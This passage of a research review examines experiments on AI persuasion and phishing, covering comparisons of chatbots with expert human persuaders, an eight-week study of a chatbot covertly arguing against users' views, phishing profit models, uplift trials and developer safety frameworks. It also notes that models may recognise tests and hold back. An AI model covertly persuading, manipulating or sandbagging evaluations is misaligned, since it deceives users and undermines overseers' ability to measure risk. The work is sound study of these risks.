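Heiding, Verdun and colleagues conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation, not unusually persuasive AI. They estimate that phone scams would lose money with human callers on US wages but make a profit with several of the AI voices. But scammers can hire cheaper labour elsewhere. In a forum reply, Heiding pointed to the team's earlier email study, which found AI more cost-efficient than even the scammers in lower-income countries. However, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than AI, and Greenberg adds that scam compounds also make money by ransoming these workers.

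## Do persuasion experiments have the same flaws?

The romance-scam experiment had 22 participants, and its human partners had six hours of training. Experiments on political persuasion usually have hundreds or thousands of participants, and some have recruited much stronger human opponents.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message or chat with a persuader, and rate their agreement again. A control group does the same but reads or chats about something unrelated. Suppose agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who chat with an AI, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The AI's effect is 10 points, because agreement would have risen by 2 points anyway. To compare AI with people, researchers add a group that chats with a human persuader, and subtract the human's effect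 from the AI's.

### From online volunteers to world champions

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 online debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side of a random topic, such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent saw the participant's age, gender, politics and a few other details.

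When GPT-4 had those details, the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Without them, the odds were 22% higher, but the interval ran from −16% to 77%, so GPT-4 may have been no more persuasive than a person.

The human opponents had little reason to try hard. An earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, gives the payment as a flat £2.50 and mentions no bonus for changing anyone's mind. Participants also had to argue their own side throughout, which can harden their views. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with access to participants' personal details, opinions tended to move away from the opponent's side, so the human opponents that GPT-4 beat were, on average, not persuading people.

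The journal paper originally reported that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher with the details, but the interval ran from −3% to 128%. GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the details, but that doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. The advantage may have come from GPT-4's general ability rather than the tailoring.

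In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave both sides a financial motive. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had told them to promote, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the persuader and 59.9% when a person was. With 354 quiz takers in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

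The human persuaders were still ordinary members of an online panel. A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 found a smaller lead that could be due to chance (62.6% to 59.3%). It had no human persuaders of its own, so Liu and colleagues reused the human results from the first experiment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 members of the public; professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; and debaters who had all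 reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI effect divided by human effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
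| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The AI's effect was about 13 or 14 points whoever it competed with, so the ratio in the last column depends almost entirely on how persuasive the humans were. The AI's effect was nearly three times that of the public, but less than 1.5 times that of coached debaters.

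Several objections to the phishing studies don't apply to this experiment. It had nearly 300 human persuaders, whereas Heiding and colleagues compared AI with a single email written by their own team. The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best and had three weeks' notice. The experiment also used ten topics and six AI models, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual pairing of topic and model. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI.

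The AI did have some expert help. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, because that strategy had been the most effective in earlier experiments. The debaters learned this only during coaching, when they could read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and check what the AI would have said. They improved by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

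### Speed, length and facts

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, and the researchers prevented everyone from pasting text, to keep out AI-written answers. Campaigners and scammers can paste from a script, so the ban on pasting probably held the humans back.

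To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed one version of the AI to 92 seconds per reply and limited each reply to about 55 words. This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That interval makes this tie much better supported than the one between the AI and expert phishing emails. The comparison may slightly favor the AI, because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges against the debaters' 4.7, so it wrote about a quarter more words in total.

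The AI was no more persuasive per word than the experts, but a campaign that replaced its staff with AI would have no reason to slow it down.

The researchers think the number of facts explains the advantage. The fast AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Earlier experiments also found that conversations with more claims persuaded people more.

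However, the slowed AI only tied with the debaters, which doesn't fit this explanation well, because it made more than twice as many claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts more carefully, or relied more on something else. Slowing the AI also changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep the length fixed and vary the number of claims at random.

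The other two experiments were unequal in different ways. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more than it did. They also gave participants four minutes for an opening and three for each of the two later stages, which can hamper a slow typist but not a model. GPT-4 had no clear lead in that experiment unless it had personal details. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote only 14.

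Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude did better partly because it used more words of certainty, such as "completely" and "absolutely". The larger study doesn't support that explanation, because the AI in that study used fewer such words than the humans and still did better.

### Did people know they were talking to an AI?

None of the three teams told participants beforehand whether their partner was an AI. In the debates, though, participants who faced GPT-4 identified it about three times out of four, while those who faced a person guessed no better than chance. Participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. Perhaps people find it easier to concede to an AI, or they assumed that a very good argument must have come from an AI.

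Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask participants to guess whether their partner was human or AI, because most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. But a partner that produces 300 words in under a second is unlikely to pass as human, and participants rated the slowed AI as noticeably more human-like than the fast one. The comparison between the two therefore includes any effect of seeming more human as well as the effect of speed.

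This may not matter much for political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But when a scammer poses as a bank or a grandson, the target has to believe the sender's identity as well as the argument.

### Would anyone stay to listen?

Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to have the conversation. Outside the experiment, people can close the chat window, and most would never have opened it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure.

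In some of these experiments, chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts, but a campaign can show an advert to millions of people who didn't ask for it, whereas a chatbot needs someone to talk to it. A six-minute chat moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than video adverts usually do, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and also found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts.

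Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. The overall effect depends on both:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × average effect on those who do

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 3% of those invited take part, average opinion among everyone invited moves by 0.3 points. Phishing studies that bypass the spam filter also leave out how many people the message would reach, because they measure only what happens to emails that arrive.

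### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

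| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who encountered the topic | 60% | Everyone who had the conversation |
| Place in the conversation | A passing remark about something related | The assigned topic |
| Median words on basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Time until the researchers measured opinions | Up to several weeks | None |
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
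| Effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 21-fold difference between the effects of open and covert persuasion in the last row means very little, because the interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The row above uses all three survey questions and is more precise. The ratio there is about 10, though the covert effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.069, and at 0.069 the ratio would be about 5.

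The two groups also differed in much more than secrecy. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers paid them to use the chatbot and added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances to bring it up. After adjusting for these people, the effect on the rest was about 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

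Some of the remaining gap is probably due to timing. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the corresponding figure was 0.14. The researchers didn't choose that group at random, so the estimate is rough. The rest may be because a passing remark is a weaker argument than a whole conversation.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to be positive about social media with some participants and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topic and comparison group differed, but the hidden instructions worked much better when people had to discuss the subject. To measure the effect of secrecy alone, researchers would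 need to give everyone the same conversation and tell a random half that the AI is trying to persuade them.

The result isn't an upper limit on covert persuasion either. The researchers told the chatbot to raise the topic briefly and at most once per conversation, and a determined company could make its chatbot pushier. That might lose the company customers, because even this restrained version made users more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

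### Do changed opinions lead to action?

Changing a number on a scale takes no effort, so researchers can't assume it predicts what someone will do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were sometimes unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Each participant got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

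Hackenburg and colleagues say the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is much less certain because the control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is 14.7 pence, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11.

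Most of the gain came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The canvassers also had to type, whereas fundraisers usually talk to people. Participants donated from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than savings.

### Do the effects last?

In September 2026, the team surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. The remaining human effect may be zero, so the later ratio of the two effects (nearly five, up from less than two) is close to meaningless. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and found no clear difference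 between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a canvasser.

Another preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations could lower people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. Conversations meant to strengthen those views had no clear effect.

The follow-up also helps with an old worry about these experiments, that participants guess the purpose and give the answer the researchers want. Someone who rates a policy, hears arguments for it and then rates it again can easily guess what that answer is. A control group that chats about something else gets no such hint, so subtracting its change doesn't remove the effect of guessing. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is less vulnerable to this problem because both groups get the same hint.

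Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who changed their answers only to be polite wouldn't still give the same answers months later. This is a good reason to believe that the 1.9 points that lasted were real. The other 11 points may have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness, and the follow-up doesn't show which. The Zurich team kept its Reddit experiment secret to avoid this problem, which raised serious ethical concerns. A milder remedy is to ask for the second rating days later in a survey that seems unrelated.

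### Does the average study find an AI advantage?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the experiments that had directly compared models with people by May 2025. Only seven studies met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An older review, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang), covered 121 experiments on AI communicators of many kinds and also found them about as persuasive as humans overall.

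The 12 results behind the average vary a lot. Chance doesn't explain about 76% of the variation between them, so the studies probably weren't measuring the same thing. Some asked people to rate vaccination messages, and others counted quiz answers. They include the debates by Salvi and colleagues and the quiz by Liu and colleagues. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the comparisons participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

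In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together accounted for 82% of the variation. But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit those results too closely. One sign of this is its estimate that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are more persuasive than GPT-4, other things being equal, which is hard to believe.

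Later work has superseded the meta-analysis on conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded more conversations than the seven studies had participants, and they used newer models against better opponents. Their result contradicts the older average less than it seems to, because their AI also tied with humans when limited to short, slow replies.

The evidence is less clear for single messages, the format closest to a phishing email. All seven single-message comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about current models. The 2026 experiments didn't test this format.

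### What carries over to fraud?

AI leads in political conversations mainly because it supplies more facts, which may be of little use in a phishing email. An email about an expiring password has no room or need for 37 facts. The lead could matter more in an investment scam, where the target asks questions and quick, detailed answers are reassuring. Participants in the policy experiments were also very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

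The quiz comes closest to fraud of these experiments, because quiz takers who believed a false answer lost money. They got about 30% of answers wrong when working alone, 38% when a human tried to mislead them, and 45% when Claude did. Claude therefore caused an extra 15 percentage points of errors, and the humans an extra 8. Claude was 1.9 times as effective as the humans when measured by these extra errors, but only 1.3 times as effective when measured by how often people chose the false answer, because that count includes many people who would have chosen it anyway.

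The quiz takers still risked very little, and the researchers had told them only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". A fraud victim risks far more and often has a reason to be suspicious.

Averages on an opinion scale are even harder to apply to fraud. An average shift of 5 points out of 100 could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that 5% of people changed their minds completely and the rest didn't move. A political campaign might welcome either, but a fraudster gains nothing if a thousand people become slightly more willing to send money but none of them sends any. Researchers would need to report how many people switched from refusing to agreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues report the equivalent for policy proposals. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human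 persuaders.

How long an effect lasts matters less in some frauds than in politics. A campaign needs a change of opinion to last until election day, but a thief can use a stolen password even if its owner has doubts an hour later. In a romance scam, the deception has to survive for weeks, and the quiz results give some reason to doubt that AI's early advantage would last that long. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders.

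## Do these studies show how much AI helps an attacker?

Only indirectly. Almost all the experiments so far randomise the people who receive the messages, and measuring uplift directly requires randomising the attackers.

### Randomising the attackers

To measure uplift in phishing, researchers would need to take these steps:

1. Recruit people to play the attackers, and record their experience of phishing, programming and AI.
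2. Pick half of them at random to work with AI. Both groups keep the internet and any other tools a real attacker would have.
3. Give everyone the same targets, the same goal and the same number of hours.
4. Collect everything they produce. People who produce nothing stay in the results and score zero.
5. Remove anything harmful and send the messages to randomly chosen recipients. Whoever counts the results shouldn't know which group wrote which message.
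6. Compare the average number of successes per attacker in the two groups.

The sample size is the number of attackers. A trial with 20 attackers has a sample of 20 even if they send 10,000 emails.

In *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, Mishra and Varshney (2025) carried out roughly the first four steps. They asked 30 first-year students in India, none with experience of phishing or web programming, to write a phishing email and build a web page to go with it. A random half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use only AI. All 15 students with AI finished, taking about 3 hours on average. Only 3 of the 15 with the internet finished, and that group spent about 7 hours each.

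The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it shows less about how much AI helps an attacker than it seems to. Nobody sent the emails, so we don't know whether they would have fooled anyone. The web page was probably the hard part for students who had never built one. If so, the trial mostly measured help with programming. The AI group also couldn't use the internet, whereas a real attacker would use both AI and the internet. The investigator who watched every session knew which group each student was in.

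Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run similar trials, mostly in other fields. They report that people in the control group can easily cheat by opening a chatbot, which makes the measured uplift too small. Some researchers offer an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to cheating and the team can exclude their data. Students and professionals also lack a criminal's motives, so they may give up sooner or take fewer risks.

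### What have trials in other areas found?

The research organisation RAND ran a larger trial on hacking for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). All 157 participants attempted a series of simulated attacks, and half of the participants were given AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Most estimates weren't statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

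Novices who finished with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it. This comparison involves few people, and it is also hard to interpret because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish. If AI keeps slower people from giving up, the AI group's finishers will include more of them, and the measured gain in speed will understate the real one.

In biology, how much AI helps depends heavily on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials whose results range from no significant uplift, in a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, to a fourfold gain in accuracy among 57 novices working on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, since some studies use written questions and others use a working laboratory. It recommends measuring planning,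 troubleshooting and physical work separately. Phishing has similar stages, and a large gain in writing emails may shrink to a small one by the time the attacker tries to collect the money.

Researchers can use the same design to study defenders. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that helps security analysts sort through emails reported as phishing. Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. Microsoft ran the trial and sells the agent, but the measure is good because it combines accuracy and speed. A phishing trial could similarly count successful deceptions per hour.

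UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* uses a cheaper method in which nobody plays the attacker. The institute sent 14 models requests about romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft, and scored the answers against criteria developed with law-enforcement experts. It found that 88.5% of the answers gave little that a fraudster could use directly, and concluded that the models offered limited help.

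This average may understate the risk, because attackers don't choose models at random. The 5% to 7% of answers that looked ready to use or showed specialist knowledge came almost entirely from openly available models with weakened or missing safeguards, and a fraudster who knew this would use one of those models. The scores also measure only what a model provides, and a person might fail to use a good answer or do a lot with a mediocre one.

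### Worse emails, cheaper clicks

Equal click rates can hide a large uplift, and so can a lower click rate for the AI. In Braunschweig, the expert's tailored emails did better than the AI's but took seven minutes each, while Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI email at about $0.03. (They also give a budget of $150 for all 3,310 people, which works out at 4.5 cents each.)

Suppose an attacker emails those 3,310 people and gets the same click rates per email sent as in the experiment. The generic email takes half an hour to write and only has to be written once. Heiding and colleagues supply the other figures: one cent per email for infrastructure and an hourly wage of either $2.25 (their global average) or $34.55 (the US average).

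| Method | Clicks | Total cost, global to US wage | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generic email for everyone | 177 | $34 to $50 | $0.19 to $0.29 |
| Tailored by AI | 330 | $132 | $0.40 |
| Tailored by the expert | 794 | $902 to $13,375 | $1.14 to $16.84 |

How much AI helps an attacker depends on what the attacker would have done without it. If they would have tailored emails by hand, AI cuts the cost per click to about a third at the global wage and about a fortieth at the US wage, even though its emails are less than half as effective. If they would have sent a generic email, AI raises the cost per click but gets nearly twice as many clicks from the same list. The expert is still the better choice for deceiving one particular executive, because a few dollars of labour hardly matter.

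The table leaves out the cost of building the AI tool and any time spent running it. It also assumes that filters let through the same share of each kind of email, and it doesn't cover what happens after a recipient clicks.

Counting only clicks can greatly exaggerate how much AI helps an attacker. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per email by hand, while the automated version cost about four cents per email. If 54% of recipients clicked on either kind and the AI emails took a minute each of the attacker's time, the attacker would get about 34 times as many clicks per hour with AI. Suppose also that one click in ten leads to a payment, and that each payment takes five hours to collect. Each payment then requires about 10.4 hours of emailing by hand or about 20 minutes with AI, plus five hours of collecting either way. The attacker earns only about three times as much per hour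 with AI, because it speeds up the emailing but not the collecting.

Heiding and colleagues describe fully automated phishing as needing 92% less human time, and in their conclusion they restate this as a 92% cut in costs. But the 92% comes from emails that people checked, which took 2 minutes 41 seconds each instead of 34 minutes. Their profit table gives 4 minutes 24 seconds for those emails, which would make the time saving 87%.

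### Is phishing up to 50 times as profitable with AI?

According to the abstract of the same paper, AI increases the profitability of phishing "by up to 50×" in large campaigns. The model behind the paper's profit estimates is simple:

profit per email = payoff × click rate × share of clicks that pay − wage × time − fixed costs

The profit per hour is the profit per email divided by the time spent on each email. Only the click rates come from the behaviour of the 101 volunteers. The payoff of $136 is an industry estimate, the share of clicks that lead to a payoff comes from marketing, and the time per email is assumed to be 30 minutes for the human expert and one minute for the AI.

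The paper doesn't derive the figure of 50, and its profit table supports several others. At the global wage and the highest payment rate, fully automated AI earns $341.90 an hour, which is 36 times the expert's $9.40 and 127 times the control email's $2.70. At the middle payment rate, AI earns 82 times as much as the expert. The closest ratio to 50 is 52, which compares human-checked AI emails with the control email. At US wages the human methods all lose money, so there is no meaningful ratio. The ratios vary this much because the human profits are close to zero, so dividing by them turns small differences in profit into large differences in the ratio.

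The most important assumption is that the expert email takes 30 minutes per recipient, even though the researchers wrote it only once. If we spread the half-hour over the 24 people who got the email, the expert earns about $277 an hour at the highest payment rate, and AI's advantage falls from 36 times to 1.2 times. This correction applies only where one text suits everyone, as it did when the expert email got its 54%.

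The small sample matters much less for hourly earnings than for click rates. Even if the AI's true click rate were 35% instead of 54%, the AI would still earn about 23 times as much per hour as the expert under the published assumptions.

Profit per hour is also the right measure only if the attacker never runs out of targets. With a fixed list of targets, at the global wage and the highest payment rate, AI earns about $5.70 per target and the expert about $4.70, before the cost of building the tool. The team puts that cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of skilled work. They say AI becomes more profitable than the expert at around 5,000 targets whatever the payment rate, but the inputs in their table imply about 15,400 to 16,000. At 5,000 targets and the highest payment rate, the expert would make about $23,400 and the AI about $12,300.

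The model still supports the weaker claim that automation makes tailored phishing worthwhile for more attackers. It omits the time needed to turn a click into money, so all its profit estimates are probably too high, as the researchers point out.

### Who operated the AI?

In most of these studies, a researcher chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided which output to use. Heiding and colleagues, for example, compared several models and picked the one whose emails they found most credible and relevant. A novice with a chatbot would probably get fewer clicks, but could still gain more from AI than an expert does, because the gain also depends on how badly the novice would have done without it.

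The results from the Braunschweig tool, by contrast, probably understate how much AI helps a capable attacker. Czybik and colleagues chose small local models because they assumed an attacker who avoids commercial AI services for secrecy, and they made little effort to optimise the instructions. They call the result "a conservative lower bound" on how effective personalised attacks can be. That is reasonable for an attacker with better models and more patience, but not for a beginner, who couldn't have built the tool.

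*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* comes closer to ordinary use because GPT-4 and the students worked from the same short instructions. But the students didn't use GPT-4 themselves, and a student who did might have improved its messages or picked the worst one.

Even a proper uplift trial needs people at several levels of skill, because an average over everyone could hide a large gain for beginners and none for experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest improvement in their abilities can matter more. Skill with AI also matters. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but perhaps a lot for the same person six months later.

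### How old are the models?

Studies of people take time to run and publish, so papers from 2026 report results for GPT-4 (which OpenAI released in 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open models used in Braunschweig. Developers have since released far more capable models.

Old results still provide some evidence about the present. If GPT-4 could write a convincing text message from a short request, a stronger model presumably can too, and anyone who saved a copy of an open model can keep using it. Old click rates are a less reliable guide, since people may have grown warier and filters may have changed. Companies also withdraw models and tighten their safeguards. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study.

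Findings of little or no uplift go out of date fastest. The RAND trial ended in January 2026 and found limited evidence that AI helped people complete whole attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), who included some of the same researchers, compared AI agents with humans in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that AI's abilities had outgrown the simpler settings used before, and called for tests against active defenders. A phishing study in which GPT-4 failed to beat human writers would be equally weak evidence about a current model.

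Developers could keep the evidence up to date by running uplift trials on each new model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs such trials with experts in biology, and that outsiders can't replicate them. It also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model held back during a trial, the uplift would look smaller than it is, so a lower score for a newer model might not mean that it helps attackers less.

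## What standards should these studies meet?

No single accepted standard covers human tests of AI phishing and persuasion. Researchers can borrow from reviews of phishing research, reporting rules for medical trials, and AI developers' own tests, but each leaves out something these studies need.

### Existing guidelines

Zhuo and colleagues rate the quality of a phishing study by the type of experiment and the number of people per group. A simulation with more than 1,000 people per group counts as large, and one with fewer than 70 as small. For tasks in which people sort or judge emails, the limits are 300 and 55. The reviewers chose these limits to class about 30% of existing studies as large and about 30% as small, so the limits aren't requirements. The reviewers also ask for power calculations and for effect sizes, which they say researchers had almost never reported in 20 years.

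The ratings don't account for the number of lures. IBM's test, which sent each of two emails to 800 people, would count as medium. Sending each email to 2,000 people would make it count as large, although the result would still depend on one email per author.

Baki and Verma list the omissions that most often stopped them from combining studies. Some papers didn't give the size of each group, and others gave only a p-value, which shows whether a difference could be due to chance but not how big it is. Of the 26 studies that looked at age, they could calculate an effect size for six. Reporting the missing figures would let others calculate effect sizes, but a study could do that and still make an unfair comparison, such as a tailored AI email against a mass mailing.

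Many medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, most recently updated in 2025. It includes items on how researchers chose the sample size and assigned participants, and on reporting both relative and absolute effects when the outcome is yes or no. Under its extension for equivalence trials, researchers also report the margin, and under its extension for AI in medicine, they report which version of the system they used. Phishing researchers could adopt nearly all of this. But CONSORT covers reporting, so following it makes a weak baseline easier to spot but doesn't prevent one. It also has no item on whether one email can represent everything its author might have written.

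### What do AI developers' frameworks require?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but removed it in April 2025, and said it would rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covered only risks that met several criteria, including that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Manipulation often works slowly, so there is a case for treating it separately, but removing persuasion meant that no persuasion result, however alarming, could trigger the framework's safeguards.

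Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Others also test for it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the threshold depends on uplift. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

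Action is supposed to start earlier, at an "alert threshold" based on test results, expert judgement and other information. Staff then assess how close the model is to the main threshold and plan a response. If the model has reached the main threshold, the company releases it only after preparing a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) and getting internal approval. If staff think the model is still far off, they may only adjust the alert threshold.

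Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define how many people would have to change their minds, or by how much. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold to one release. Of 610 participants in the UK, 421 chatted with a model instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards of common arguments. The model did better than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from its predecessor, and the results did "not near alert thresholds".

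Outsiders can't check that last claim, because the company doesn't publish the threshold values. The same report gives much more detail about hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which reached the alert threshold, but none of 13 harder ones. The comparison with the older model is also imprecise. Even if 421 people had chatted with each model, the difference between success rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

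Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes a section on independent external testing.

The Gemini 3 Pro tests did not measure whether people fall for ordinary phishing emails written by the model. The manipulation study measured what happens when people talk to the model, and the hacking challenges measured skills such as reconnaissance and building tools.

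### Google DeepMind's 2026 human studies

The company later published a fuller version of its method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For half of those who chatted, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

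This study is a model for other researchers in several respects. The team measured behaviour as well as opinions, covered several topics and countries, and published its protocols and the counts behind its ratios. Including several countries mattered because results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The earlier release test couldn't have shown this because it covered only the UK.

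The studies measure what a conversation with AI adds to the baseline, a set of cards. Because nobody chatted with a human persuader, the studies can't show what AI adds for a manipulator who could hire people to talk.

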